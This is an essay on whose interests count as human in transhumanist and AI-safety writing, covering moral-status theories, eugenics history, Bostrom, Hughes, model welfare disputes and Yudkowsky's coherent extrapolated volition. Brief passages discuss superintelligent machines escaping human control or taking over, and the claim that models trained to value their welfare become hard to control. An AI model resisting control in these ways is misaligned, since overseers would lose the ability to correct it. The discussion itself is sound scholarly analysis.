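# Who counts as human in transhumanist and AI-safety thought, and who may be left out

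## What it means to count as human, and who is arguing about it

Transhumanism is a movement that favours using technology to extend human abilities and lifespan far beyond their present limits. AI safety is research and policy work to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including the loss of human control over it. People in both fields often say they work on behalf of humanity. Their critics answer that they have in mind one kind of human, whose chief feature is intelligence, and that disabled, poor and non-Western people do not fit this picture well. Much of the dispute's vocabulary comes from moral philosophers, who have long argued about which beings matter for their own sake. The dispute is bitter largely because governments in the early twentieth century sterilised people whom officials had judged to be of low intelligence.

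### Three senses of "human"

In biology, a human is any member of the species *Homo sapiens*. An embryo and a patient in a permanent coma are as human in this sense as a healthy adult, but the definition alone doesn't settle how people should treat them.

A campaigner who insists that prisoners are human too is making a moral claim. Philosophers would put it in terms of *moral status*, which a being has if its interests count morally for its own sake. *The Grounds of Moral Status*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines the term so that a dog has moral status if there is at least some reason to spare it suffering for its own sake, whatever the consequences for anyone else, while a fingernail has no moral status. Many philosophers also speak of full moral status, the highest degree, which includes a very strong presumption against being killed or experimented on, even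 to save several others. All beings with full moral status have it equally. Philosophers call a being with full moral status a *person*. This definition leaves open whether all humans are persons and whether all persons are human, since an intelligent Martian might be a person too.

"Humanity" can also mean the group whose interests or values a project claims to serve. It is often unclear who belongs to that group. Bruiger (2021), in *The Value Alignment Problem*, points out that humans disagree about the values an AI system is meant to follow. Battaglia (2026), in *A Tale of Two Anthropocentric Abstractions*, finds that writers on AI ethics rely on an abstract figure of "the human" defined by moral agency, the capacity to be responsible for what one does. That figure excludes some members of the species, such as infants, who are not held responsible for their actions.

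The most serious kind of exclusion involves the moral sense of "human" and denies people equal moral status. Americans once allowed infants with Down syndrome to die, although nobody doubted that the infants were biologically human.

The constituency sense gives rise to two more. The first is omission from the group whose wishes or harms count in a decision. The political philosopher John Rawls derived principles of justice from an imagined agreement among the members of a society, and he left people with physical disabilities out of the agreement because he assumed they are not fully cooperating members. He did not argue that they were lesser persons, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* notes a dispute over whether he could consistently hold both positions. The second is exclusion from the benefits. *What is Transhumanism?*, an FAQ from the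 main transhumanist association, Humanity+, advises readers who hope to live long enough to outgrow present human limits to save some money for future life-extension treatments, which is little help to people with nothing to save. Since Humanity+ also defines its aim as making such technologies widely available, this exclusion would be a failure by the movement's own standard.

### What moral status depends on

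On the *capacity view*, moral status depends on mental abilities. Immanuel Kant based it on autonomy, the ability to set one's own goals through reasoning. More recent candidates include awareness of oneself as existing through time and the ability to care about things. A much less demanding version requires only sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. On the *membership view*, moral status comes from being human or from being in human relationships, whatever one's abilities.

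The capacity view counts the intelligent Martian as a person, and it does not make anyone's worth depend on ancestry. But it has trouble with infants and with some people who have a profound cognitive disability (a lasting limitation of thinking, learning or communication, though most are far milder). If a person must be able to reason about what to do, an infant is not a person. One reply is that the infant will acquire the ability later. But as the philosopher Joel Feinberg observed, a potential president of the United States has no claim to command the army, and some disabled people will never acquire the ability. Requiring only sentience would include every conscious human being, but it would also include most animals on the same footing, a result that a few philosophers welcome but most people do not.

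Sentience and reason come in degrees, so a theory has to justify how much is enough as well as which property counts. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* applies this requirement to theories of moral status generally. Without a threshold, the cleverer of two adults would have the stronger right not to be killed.

The membership view easily includes the infant and the disabled adult, because both are human. It is harder to explain why being human should matter. Species membership depends on descent and genes, which are not obviously morally important in themselves. Suppose that Martians are as clever as humans, and that a Martian child has the same profound disability as a human child. A rule that protects only the human child looks arbitrary. Some philosophers therefore extend the rule to every species whose typical members can reason, but this also has odd results. Jeff McMahan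 imagines artificially enhanced "Superchimps" who come to outnumber ordinary chimpanzees. The norm for the species would then shift, and the ordinary chimpanzees would rise in moral status without changing in any way.

Other versions appeal to relationships instead of biology. Eva Kittay, a philosopher who writes on disability and care, proposes that being someone's child is enough for moral status. But a relationship gives reasons only to those in it, and a human baby's moral status ought to bind even a visiting Martian who has no such relationship to the baby. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy survey of these theories concludes that none fully accounts for the equal status of infants and cognitively disabled people without giving most animals the same status.

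The philosophical dispute is about the moral status of people who lack self-awareness or practical reason altogether. Philosophers also disagree about whether there are any such people, and about how anyone could tell. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on cognitive disability, no serious philosopher argues that people who cannot see, hear or walk have a lower moral status, and few would deny full status to people with mild or moderate cognitive disabilities.

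### How intelligence came to rank people

Outside philosophy, institutions have drawn the line much higher. In *The Problem with Intelligence* (2020), the philosopher Stephen Cave traces the idea behind this to Aristotle, who held that those with reason should rule and that those without it are slaves by nature. For most of the next two thousand years, Europeans justified power by inheritance or divine right and valued piety above cleverness. On Cave's account, they revived Aristotle's argument from the seventeenth century onwards, partly because European states wanted a justification for conquering and enslaving people overseas. Scientists later tried to measure intelligence. They started by measuring skulls, but by the middle of the nineteenth century the results had discredited the method.

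Francis Galton, an English scientist, argued in *Hereditary Genius* (1869) that mental ability is inherited and decides who succeeds in life. In 1883 he coined the word *eugenics* for the attempt to improve a human population by influencing who is born. The French psychologist Alfred Binet designed the first test resembling a modern IQ test in 1905 to find children who needed special teaching. He and Théodore Simon recommended lessons in attention and discipline so that these children could learn how to learn. In the United States H. H. Goddard, who ran a research laboratory at a school for "feeble-minded" children, wanted instead to use the test to place such children in institutions, as *Intelligence Process vs. Content and Academic Performance* recounts. Lewis Terman of Stanford published an expanded version in 1916 and predicted that testing would reveal large racial differences in intelligence.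 During the First World War psychologists tested 1.75 million American recruits. Carl Brigham of Princeton used the data to rank "Nordic" people at the top and black Americans at the bottom. He later admitted that his analysis of inherited racial difference was baseless.

"Feeble-minded" was a loose label. *Feeble-mindedness* (1915), by the editor of the *Journal of Heredity*, quotes a definition based on whether someone could perform his duties "in the position of life to which he is born", which made social class part of the diagnosis. The case of Carrie Buck, described in Encyclopedia Virginia's *Buck v. Bell (1927)*, shows how little evidence was needed to apply the label. Buck was seventeen and pregnant, by her own account after a rape, and her foster parents took the pregnancy as proof of promiscuity and so of feeble-mindedness. A court committed her to a state institution in 1924,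 and its superintendent chose her to test Virginia's new sterilisation law. Of the seven local witnesses who testified about her and her family, only two had ever met her. The Supreme Court upheld the sterilisation order by eight votes to one, and a surgeon sterilised her in October 1927. Historians have since found evidence that the diagnosis was false. Her daughter, whom the courts had also counted as feeble-minded, made the honour roll at school.

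By the 1970s, American authorities had sterilised at least 60,000 people against their will under laws in 30 states, according to *Eugenics and Scientific Racism*, a fact sheet from the US National Human Genome Research Institute. Britain, where the eugenics movement began, passed a Mental Deficiency Act in 1913 but never adopted sterilisation laws. Nazi Germany forcibly sterilised at least 400,000 people and killed at least 70,000 adults and 5,200 children in the name of "euthanasia". Several defendants at the Nuremberg trials cited Buck v. Bell, the 1927 US Supreme Court ruling that upheld forced sterilisation.

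Cave argues that the word "intelligence" is still tied to this history and is used both to describe people and to grade them. He objects to people using it uncritically when they talk about AI. One of his examples is a 2014 article in which Stephen Hawking and three other scientists called everything civilisation has to offer a product of human intelligence. Cave points out that even Galton thought zeal and hard work mattered as well. Cave does not want to abandon the term, and he does not claim that its history discredits intelligence research as a whole. He takes no side on the science of general intelligence.

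Cave's evidence that the old associations still do harm is uneven. A study of American universities found fewer women and African Americans in the disciplines whose members most prize brilliance. This is a correlation, and Cave's extension of it to technology companies is plausible but indirect. Two of his other claims are closer to conjecture. He suggests that commentators dwell on the lawyers AI might put out of work because intelligence marks the professional class, although research points to greater harm for people who are already marginalised. He also suggests that affluent white men talk most about superintelligent machines because their status has long rested on a claim to superior intelligence. If he is right, that would explain who fears these machines, but not whether the fear is justified.

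### The parties

The biologist Julian Huxley, himself a eugenicist, coined the term "transhumanism" in 1957, but an organised movement formed only in the 1980s, in California. Farman (2022), in *Transhumanism*, describes its early members as space enthusiasts, computer scientists and people interested in cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them. Many transhumanists hope to become *posthuman*, with abilities that greatly exceed those of any present human. They hope to do this through *enhancement*, the use of technology to raise a person's abilities rather than treat an illness. Thomas (2024), in *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism*, distinguishes a libertarian wing, which stresses each individual's right to upgrade, from a left-leaning one around the sociologist James Hughes, which wants the benefits of enhancement to reach everyone.

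AI-safety writers worry mainly that people will build machines they cannot control. Much of their technical work is on *alignment*, which means making an AI system pursue the goals or values that people intend it to have. This raises the question of whose values those should be. One attempt at an answer is Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", under which an AI would do what humans would agree on if they knew more and had thought longer.

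Among the critics, disability philosophers oppose *ableism*, which means treating people as worth less because they lack certain abilities. Kittay and Licia Carlson object in particular to comparisons between cognitively disabled people and animals. Peter Singer and McMahan draw such comparisons in a debate that began by challenging how humans treat animals and foetuses. Disabled people entered it as test cases. Anita Silvers went further than most critics and questioned whether the concept of moral status is useful.

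Critics who write on race and colonialism argue from history. As Farman puts it, European thought defined the supposedly universal human being in a way that excluded women, on the ground that they had less reason than men, and left Africans and Indigenous peoples open to enslavement and extermination. The theorist Sylvia Wynter calls this version of the human "Man". Farman thinks transhumanists repeat the pattern when they value only the kinds of mind that computation can capture.

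Defenders of human dignity hold that all people have equal worth simply for being human. Some oppose transhumanism as fiercely as Farman does, and the political scientist Francis Fukuyama has called it one of the greatest threats to humanity. But they want to protect a common human nature, and many anthropologists, like transhumanists, doubt that any fixed human nature exists.

Critics often treat transhumanism and AI safety as a single target. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, for example, group both with several other movements under the label TESCREAL. Transhumanism and AI safety do share some founders. The philosopher Nick Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, now Humanity+, in 1998. He later set up the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), which Bruiger credits with galvanising discussion of AI safety. Yudkowsky helped edit the transhumanists'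 collective statement of their views and co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. *The Transhumanist FAQ* (Bostrom 2003) already listed uncontrolled AI among the risks of new technology. A year earlier, Bostrom had classed permanently losing the chance to develop into posthumanity as an existential risk, on a par with threats of extinction, even if human life continued in some form.

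Yet many safety researchers are not transhumanists, and their work does not require them to be. Someone who tests whether an AI system obeys its operators needs no opinion on cryonics or on uploading minds to computers. Thomas reports that even Bostrom and Hughes have become ambivalent about the transhumanist label. The aims of transhumanists and safety researchers can also conflict directly. Some transhumanists expect machine intelligence to supersede biological humans and regard this as the next stage in the development of the universe, while fear of being superseded is a major motive for alignment work.

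## The transhumanist view: persons matter, whatever their species

When accused of having a narrow idea of who counts, transhumanists reply that theirs is wider than the ordinary one because it can include animals, technologically altered people and any machine that turns out to have a mind. A rule that protects only members of the human species doesn't protect a chimpanzee or a thinking computer, and it is unclear whether it would protect a distant descendant with heavily altered genes.

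### How "all sentience" entered the Declaration

The movement's founding statement did not contain this idea at first. In March 1998 Bostrom circulated a draft, *Transhumanist Principles 2.1*, whose last clause committed transhumanists to "scientific humanism" and political neutrality and did not mention sentience. In an exchange about the draft, he then proposed a new clause extending the movement's concern to "all sentience", including that of animals, artificial minds and "possible extraterrestrial species". On 8 April, in a message headed *Transhumanist Declaration* (1998), he announced a version "that will have to do for now".

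Later editors kept the principle and changed the examples. The 2002 text, reprinted in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, drops the extraterrestrials and adds posthumans. Baily, Sandberg and colleagues (1998) wrote the original of *The Transhumanist Declaration*, but the board of Humanity+ adopted the present wording in March 2009. Humans now come first in the list, followed by non-human animals and "any future artificial intellects, modified life forms, or other intelligences". The 2009 text also includes a request, absent from the 2002 text, that policy makers respect the interests and dignity of "all people around the globe".

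The sentience clause covers many beings but doesn't settle how much each one counts. Someone who favours the well-being of chickens may still think that a chicken counts for much less than a child. Bostrom's *Transhumanist FAQ* is more detailed. More than fifty people commented on drafts of its first version, and *A History of Transhumanist Thought* names the disability rights activist Kathryn Aegis among those who contributed major parts or ideas. In the 2003 edition, Bostrom rejects "speciesism", the view that moral status depends strongly on species, and calls it "human racist". He lists other factors that may combine to determine how much moral status a being has, including sentience, being a person, the capacity for autonomous moral choice and "perhaps even" membership of the same community as whoever is judging. In his view, every being that can feel pain has some moral status, and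 posthuman persons could have "at least the same level" as present humans.

By this standard, every human being who can feel pain has some moral status, but the FAQ leaves open how much, including for people with profound cognitive disabilities. The words "at least" also leave room for posthumans to have a higher status than anyone now alive. However, the FAQ states that existing people are "not disposable" and that it would be wrong to let them die needlessly in order to replace them with "better" ones. The stated goal is to give human beings the option of becoming posthuman.

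### Two fears about posthumans

*In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) makes the fullest argument that posthumans could have the same standing as ordinary humans. Bostrom argues against "bioconservatives", who generally oppose using technology to modify human nature. He says they fear that becoming posthuman would be degrading in itself and that posthumans would endanger everyone else.

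Bostrom's main example of the first fear is Leon Kass, who chaired President George W. Bush's Council on Bioethics. Kass asks for special respect for "our own given nature". He argues that turning a man into a cockroach would dehumanise him, and that trying to turn him into more than a man might do so too. Bostrom answers that cancer, malaria and dementia are also natural, and that human nature is a source of murder, genocide and racism, so being natural is no reason to keep a trait.

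Kass also predicts that technical mastery over human nature will inevitably produce feeble, contented people like those in Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*. But Bostrom points out that the rulers in that novel deliberately stunt their subjects' minds, which is the opposite of what transhumanists propose. He would guard against such rulers by leaving choices about enhancement to individuals and parents, and he cites the coercive eugenics programmes of the twentieth century as a warning against government control. This refutes Kass's claim that the outcome is inevitable, but it does not show that free choices will turn out well. Bostrom accepts that some people might turn themselves into degraded posthumans, and he would respond with education and persuasion rather than a ban.

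The second fear is of violence between posthumans and ordinary humans. George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi predict that posthumans would regard ordinary humans as "fit for slavery or slaughter", and that ordinary humans might strike first. They want the law to treat human cloning and inheritable genetic modification as crimes against humanity. Bostrom replies that modern societies already prevent groups of citizens from killing one another, although citizens differ greatly in strength and intelligence. For example, the tallest 90 per cent of the population could in principle gang up on the shortest 10 per cent, but they don't. He also doubts that there would be two camps, since people would modify themselves in different ways and to different degrees.

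The comparison with height is weaker than it looks, because tall people cannot outwit the courts, and no legal system has yet had to restrain people far more capable than everyone who runs it. Bostrom recognises the extreme form of this problem and argues that anyone who wanted to create a being able to take over the planet, such as a superintelligent machine, would have a duty to ensure that it had "humane inclinations". They should also have to make a strong case that launching it was safer than the alternative. The FAQ had already gone further and called for a superintelligence whose top goal is friendliness to humans. So transhumanists who wanted an inclusive moral standard did not conclude that people may build any being that would meet it.

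### Can equal status stretch?

Bostrom distinguishes two meanings of "dignity". One is moral status, in particular an inalienable right to a basic level of respect. The other is worthiness or nobility, a quality that some people have more of than others. He argues that posthumans could have dignity in both senses.

Fukuyama seems to deny this for the first sense. He holds that an essential human quality, "Factor X", gives every member of the species a higher moral status than the rest of nature. Bostrom reads him as fearing that if enhanced persons arrive, others will lose some of their present standing, perhaps infants, people with cognitive disabilities, or unenhanced humans in general. Bostrom compares the assumption behind this fear to an oval that can change shape but not area, so that anyone who enters pushes someone else out. But Western societies have extended full moral status to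 men without property, women and non-white people, and Bostrom thinks they could extend it to posthumans, or to some of the higher primates, without reducing anyone else's.

He is right that moral status is not a fixed quantity, but Fukuyama can accept this and still worry about the reason for giving people equal status. If people have equal status because they are human, the arrival of a very able posthuman changes nothing for the least able citizen. But if their status depends on what they can do, we need a new defence of the least able citizen's claim to it, whether or not a posthuman ever appears. The historical extensions of equal status do not test this, because the people they brought in were not less capable than those who already had it, whatever their opponents believed.

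In Bostrom's account, our dignity depends on "what we are" and on what we could become, and it makes no difference how we came to exist. This readily covers posthumans, and it covers infants if potential is enough. Whether it covers someone with a permanent and profound cognitive disability depends entirely on how one interprets "what we are". Bostrom suggests in a parenthesis that the status of some of the hardest cases, fetuses, late-stage Alzheimer patients and the brain-dead, should "perhaps be decided separately". Setting them aside is reasonable in a paper about technology, but it leaves the paper with little reassurance for those who fear for people at the margin.

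The politician Zoltan Istvan wrote the first Transhumanist Bill of Rights in 2015, and other transhumanists have since revised it. BioEdge, a bioethics news site, objected that its definition of "sentient entities" appears to leave out babies and people with severe brain damage. The objection is not decisive, because the definition starts with human beings. But it ends with "other advanced sapient life forms", and "other" implies that everyone listed before is sapient too. Sapience is a much stricter test than being able to feel.

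### Dignity that comes in degrees

The second sense of dignity does rank people. Bostrom wrote in 2005 that human beings have this quality "to widely differing degrees" and that posthumans might reach higher levels of excellence than any present human. The ranking is harmless as long as no rights depend on it. Most people already think that a saint is more admirable than a fraudster but that torturing either is equally wrong.

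*Dignity and Enhancement* (Bostrom, 2008) distinguishes the two senses of dignity. "Human Dignity" is the supposed ground of full moral status, while "Dignity as a Quality" is a kind of excellence. Bostrom distinguishes both from social status. His account of the quality follows the Hungarian-born philosopher Aurel Kolnai, who associated it with composure, restraint and serenity, and who found it in cats, bulls and the high plateau of Old Castile. It is clearly different from intelligence. Some enhancements could even reduce it, since a much greater capacity for compassion might upset a person's composure. Bostrom treats it as one virtue among many and thinks it "hardly a promising candidate" for the central role that human dignity plays in Kant's ethics.

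Other passages in Bostrom are better evidence of a hierarchy of persons. In the 2005 paper he describes the inhabitants of *Brave New World*, many of whom have engineered cognitive disabilities, as "subhuman rather than posthuman". They are fictional, and his anger is at the people who made them that way, but calling them subhuman ranks human beings by their faculties. The FAQ's references to degrees of moral status matter more, because rights depend on moral status. A threshold for full status would remove this problem. Kant thought of dignity this way, as something nobody can have more or less of. Bostrom reports Kant's view without adopting it, and notes its familiar difficulty accounting for small children and some people with cognitive disabilities.

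Charles Rubin criticized the 2008 essay on different grounds in *Commentary on Bostrom* (2008), which appeared in the same volume for the President's Council on Bioethics. He argues that posthumans would have very little dignity as a quality, rather than objecting that the concept ranks people. For Kolnai, dignity depends most on the ability "to endure what one 'gets'" without necessarily coming to like it, so it requires limits that people did not choose. Bostrom ends his essay with an imagined "Plastic World", whose inhabitants have complete power over themselves, and Rubin thinks they would have nothing to endure. He expects dignity there to become as rare as physical fitness is among people who no longer need their muscles.

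Rubin makes a good case that Kolnai was a poor ally for Bostrom to choose. It is doubtful that posthumans would be free of unchosen limits, because they would still have to live with one another, and the FAQ itself points out that a civilisation can reach only a finite amount of matter and energy. Rubin's other objection, to Bostrom's expectation that the powerful will restrain themselves out of "quiet values", is harder to answer. Rubin replies that when kings and conquerors have shown mercy, they usually had some outside reason, such as religious duty or the knowledge that their luck might change. If posthumans had no such reason, equal moral status might not do much for the people living beside them, who would have a right to decent treatment but no means of enforcing it.

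### Neither material nor origin

In 2005, Bostrom wrote of extending moral and legal recognition to all who need it, "flesh or silicon". He and Yudkowsky turned this into two principles in "The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence" (2014). Under the principle of substrate non-discrimination, two beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, even if one has a brain and the other runs on a computer. The principle of ontogeny non-discrimination applies the same rule to beings that differ only in how they came to exist, such as one that engineers built on purpose and one that parents conceived by accident.

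Both principles are conditional, so someone who thinks no computer could ever be conscious can accept them without changing their mind about any existing machine. Whether a computer could be conscious needs a separate argument. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Jeremy Pober argue that consciousness is probably "substrate flexible", meaning that it does not require the biology of Earth's organisms. International Business Times UK's *Scientists Blast Human 'Terrocentrism' in Bombshell Paper Proving Alien and AI Minds* (2026) presented this as proof, although the article's own summary uses only the word "likely". The principles also don't specify how much ability full moral status requires. They guarantee equal treatment to beings that are alike, which leaves most disputes in this field unsettled because they concern beings that differ.

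The principle about origins is the more controversial of the two among philosophers who care about relationships. If being someone's child is enough for moral status, as Kittay proposes, then how a being came to exist can matter a great deal. Jürgen Habermas had a different worry, that people who knew others had selected their genes might feel less free, and that this would damage relations between "free and equal human beings". Bostrom replied that such people would have as much choice in life as if chance had selected their genes, and that similar predictions about children from in vitro fertilisation had proved false. Habermas was not arguing that a designed child would have a lower moral status, so one can accept the principle and still think that designing children is a bad idea.

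Singularity Weblog's *A Transhumanist Manifesto [Redux]* states the point more bluntly. It calls the preference for biological minds "carbon-chauvinism" and says this preference is objectionable on the same grounds as racism.

### Hughes on citizenship and "human-racism"

James Hughes applied the comparison with racism to politics. In *Citizen Cyborg* (2004), he argued that a democracy should decide which creatures to admit to its moral and political community based on their sentience, personhood and capacity for autonomy and citizenship. He had in mind enhanced humans, apes with artificially raised intelligence and machine minds.

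In *Beyond The Human Race*, Hughes describes "human-racists" as people who believe that humanness has clear boundaries that nobody may cross. He counts Annas and Andrews among them, and says that some human-racists have religious reasons and others secular ones. He questions what exactly they want to defend, since other species share 99 per cent of human genes and nobody would deny citizenship to a person born hairy or without an upright posture. Humans and Neanderthals interbred, so prehistory supplies no sharp line either. Hughes also thinks Fukuyama is wrong to say that people granted one another rights because they recognised a biological similarity. He argues that a community that once admitted only white male property-owners can expand a little further to include "gorillas, cyborgs and mutants".

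These examples show that the species boundary is vague, but it could still matter morally, since a vague line can separate things that differ, as dusk separates day from night. The word "racism" is also a poor fit for some of the people accused of it. Racists deny equal status to people who already exist, whereas Annas and his colleagues want to prevent the creation of beings they expect to be dangerous. One could agree with them and still grant that a posthuman, once born, would have full rights.

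### An immigration policy for machines

By October 2026 Hughes was himself making a similar argument about machines. In *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans*, Hughes (2026) returns to *Humanity's End* (2010), in which the bioethicist Nick Agar had singled him out as an opponent. Agar argued that people's values depend on what kind of being they are, and that radically enhanced beings would come to see their interests as separate from ours. Even if these beings were kind, ordinary humans would live under a power they could not understand. Hughes still thinks this is a weak argument against enhancing humans, but he now thinks it is a strong one against building superintelligent machines, and against the "AI successionists" who would welcome such machines as humanity's heirs.

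He still holds to the personhood standard. He writes that he has argued for more than thirty years for "non-anthropocentric personhood ethics", based on degrees of sentience and consciousness, and he published an article on it in the journal *Futures* in 2026. He still sees legal and political personhood as a "potential destination" for machines, but he rejects granting it in advance. In his view, a democratic state should decide whether machines with a will of their own emerge at all, and should then extend their legal status gradually as they earn trust. He calls this "a conservative immigration policy for machines", and admits the irony, since he favours very open borders for human beings.

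Hughes treats the two cases differently because of continuity. A woman who receives a neural prosthesis for dementia, and later a gene therapy against ageing, "is still someone's daughter". She still votes, pays taxes and grieves. Enhanced people are produced one at a time, by medical systems that democracies can regulate. Superintelligent machines, on his account, are arriving all at once, opaque even to their makers and "aligned with profit". The range of possible machine minds is also far wider than the range of minds mammals have evolved. He thinks a cognitively enhanced elephant would be more likely to fit into human society than a machine would.

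This is a sensible policy, but it adds a requirement to the standard in *Citizen Cyborg*. Hughes now says that widening the moral circle means recognising beings prepared to live with us "in rough equality" and under moral codes that each side can understand. A machine could be sentient, self-aware and autonomous and still fail that test because it was too powerful. Read strictly, the test would also exclude infants, who have no moral code, although Hughes plainly does not intend that. The argument is easier to defend as one about political membership, because a state may refuse to admit or create a being without denying that its suffering matters.

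Hughes still treats species as evidence of what someone is like, but does not treat it as conferring moral status in itself. He would welcome human migrants because they belong to our species and so share our needs, fears and "capacity for loyalty". A defender of the older view might reply that most people were relying on this evidence all along.

Others in Hughes's circle are more hopeful about machines. Two weeks after the Agar essay, Hughes (2026) interviewed the philosopher Jamie Terence Kelly in *Free Robot Labour!*. Kelly argues that AI agents could become genuine workers, that employers would have an incentive to give them the right to sell their labour, and that these agents would then be "comrades" in the struggle against capitalism.

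### The dispute over model welfare

AI companies are beginning to face the same questions about their own products. In October 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards them, as Business Standard reported in *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (2026). The ban took effect on 12 November and applies only in extreme cases, so users may still lose patience with a model or write dark fiction with it. Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status. The ban is therefore a precaution in case Claude is sentient, much as people might avoid hurting an animal before anyone had established whether it feels pain, and does not treat Claude as a person.

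Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI business, objects on two grounds. He argues that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. If he is right, they have no interests to protect, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky's principles give them no moral status. He also argues, as TechSpot reported in December, that protecting model welfare is "very dangerous", because models that learn in training that their welfare matters will be very hard to control. That would be a reason for caution even if the models could suffer. It applies more directly to how companies train models than to a rule about how customers behave, although a model may learn about the rule.

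Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, go further and argue that granting personhood to the most advanced AI systems would be both unjustified and disastrous. Erik Hoel works at Bicameral Labs and Anthony Aguirre at the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with AI risks. Their case doesn't rest on species, as they agree that a being needs consciousness to deserve human-like rights and don't rule out conscious machines. They think the architecture of current neural networks makes consciousness unlikely, and that even a conscious system of this type would have the wrong kind of consciousness for personhood, partly because the leading systems increasingly work as swarms. A believer in substrate non-discrimination can take this argument seriously because it concerns how the systems are organised, not what they are made of. The paper recommends, among other things, that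 AI be non-conscious and that natural persons control it.

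## The AI-safety view: humanity is everyone now alive

AI-safety writers worry more about who gets a say over a superintelligent AI than about which beings could count as persons. Their usual answer is everyone now alive. Yudkowsky developed this answer in the most detail with coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), a proposal for the AI to act on humanity's considered wishes. Under CEV, animals, artificial minds and future generations get no direct say, although living humans may decide to protect them.

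### A danger to everyone

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) starts from a threat to everyone. If developers train an AI to make people smile, it may cover the solar system with tiny smiley faces, which would kill rich and poor alike. Yudkowsky thought well-meaning university and corporate researchers were much more likely than terrorists to cause such a disaster.

Developers who avoided this mistake would be tempted to take control of the world, because their machine would do exactly what they wanted. Yudkowsky calls AI programmers "ordinary shmucks" who deserve no bigger vote than anyone else. To test this, he imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are building a superintelligence and honestly want to avoid ruining the future. He would not advise them to consult only Muslims, and they would not want an atheist American to consult only people like himself. Each side would tell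 the other to include the whole world, so he concludes that he should do the same.

This is a good argument against favouring one's own side, but a weaker one for including people who will never build an AI or influence anyone who does. Two rival teams of men could treat each other with perfect fairness by agreeing to consult all adult men, so including everyone else requires a further reason.

### From what people ask for to what they would want

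Yudkowsky explains extrapolation with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond. The diamond is in box B, but Fred guesses wrong and chooses box A. Yudkowsky distinguishes this decision from Fred's *volition*, which is for box B, because Fred would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

CEV would do this for everybody and for much harder questions. The AI would model each person's mind and predict what that person would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the person they wish they were, and had "grown up farther together" with others. Suppose Fred hates Steve and wants to murder him, but believes that hatred is never a reason to kill and hopes to outgrow it. The person Fred wishes he were would be horrified at the plan, so helping Fred does not include helping him kill Steve. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal,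 describes the changes as more knowledge, more consideration of arguments, and more self-knowledge with some added self-control.

The AI would then act only where these extrapolated wishes agree. It should stop a machine from turning people into paperclips, because nearly everyone would object to that, but it should not decide pizza toppings, because people would probably still disagree about them. A strong, clear preference among 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one among 60 per cent, so agreement is not a simple majority vote.

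Yudkowsky names three things that make a volition a poor guide:

- *Spread* is unpredictability, as when nobody could know which of several things a person would end up wanting.
- *Muddle* is self-contradiction. A man who would reject a banana if he got one, and complain if he didn't, has a muddled volition about bananas.
- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. At a short distance they would readily agree once they heard the explanation, and at a long distance they would find the wish incomprehensible.

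All three should weaken a positive instruction more than a warning. If our distant future selves valued cheesecake for reasons we cannot grasp, the AI should not fill our lives with cheesecake, though it might stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes. If humanity's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should shut down safely.

By the end of the essay, Yudkowsky regarded the rules about agreement and influence as guesses about a society people might choose to live in, and no longer thought they necessarily belonged in the AI's first instructions. Those instructions should mainly direct the AI to find out what system humanity wants, which might not be CEV. Arbital describes the whole scheme as far too difficult for a first attempt at superintelligence and recommends starting with an AI that carries out limited tasks. CEV is useful in the present dispute because its designers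 had to state whose wishes to include, which authors who write of "human values" can avoid.

### Why the base is all living humans

The *extrapolation base* is the set of beings whose wishes the AI starts from. Arbital proposes using all existing humans, including very young children, uncontacted tribes, and any frozen patients whom doctors could still revive.

Arbital gives reasons for including people who have no power to support or oppose the project. Ignoring their wishes seems more "jerkish" than ignoring those of the dead. They will live in the future the AI shapes. Their relatives might take offence if the designers left them out. "Everyone alive" is also a simple boundary that people could agree on without a long negotiation, whereas any exception would invite arguments about further exceptions.

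Nonhuman mammals are outside the base for two reasons. First, humans might be wrong about how much animals matter, and including them from the start could make the mistake permanent. If people would decide on reflection to protect animals, their extrapolated wishes will include that protection anyway. Second, an extrapolated animal might want something terrible, such as to rule over other animals and make them suffer. But Arbital admits that the builders could use both reasons to leave out the rest of humanity. They could say that including other people might be a mistake, that those people's extrapolated wishes might be horrible, and that the builders' own better selves would include everyone if that were right.

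Arbital therefore relies on a third, political reason. Animals do not sponsor the project, permit it or get angry at people who try to take over the world. Arbital leaves the dead out of the base on similar grounds. If it would be fair to consult Leo Szilard, a physicist who died in 1964, the living can decide to do so, and meanwhile he "won't rise from the grave and rebuke us".

In moral philosophy terms, the base follows the membership view. A woman with a profound cognitive disability is included for the same reason as a professor, because she is human and alive, whatever her intelligence. This counts against the critics who accuse AI-safety thinkers of building a test of reason into their idea of humanity. But the political reason for leaving out animals doesn't explain why she is included. She may be no more able than a chimpanzee to sponsor the project or protest against it, and the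 chimpanzee will live in the future too. She is included because leaving her out would feel wrong, upset her family and complicate the boundary. Only the first of these reasons comes close to implying that anyone owes her inclusion.

### Infants, Alzheimer's disease and the majority

The 2004 essay discusses disability when explaining why the AI should look for agreement among all of humanity instead of giving each person what that person's own extrapolated self would want. Yudkowsky feared that the purely individual volitions of infants, "brain-damage cases" and people with Alzheimer's disease might lack "the moral and social complexity to want to be rescued", as the other 95 per cent of people would define rescue. The idea that a baby will become an adult human comes from its genes and its parents and is not yet in the mind of a six-month-old, so an AI that followed that mind too literally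 might turn infants into "autistic super-infants".

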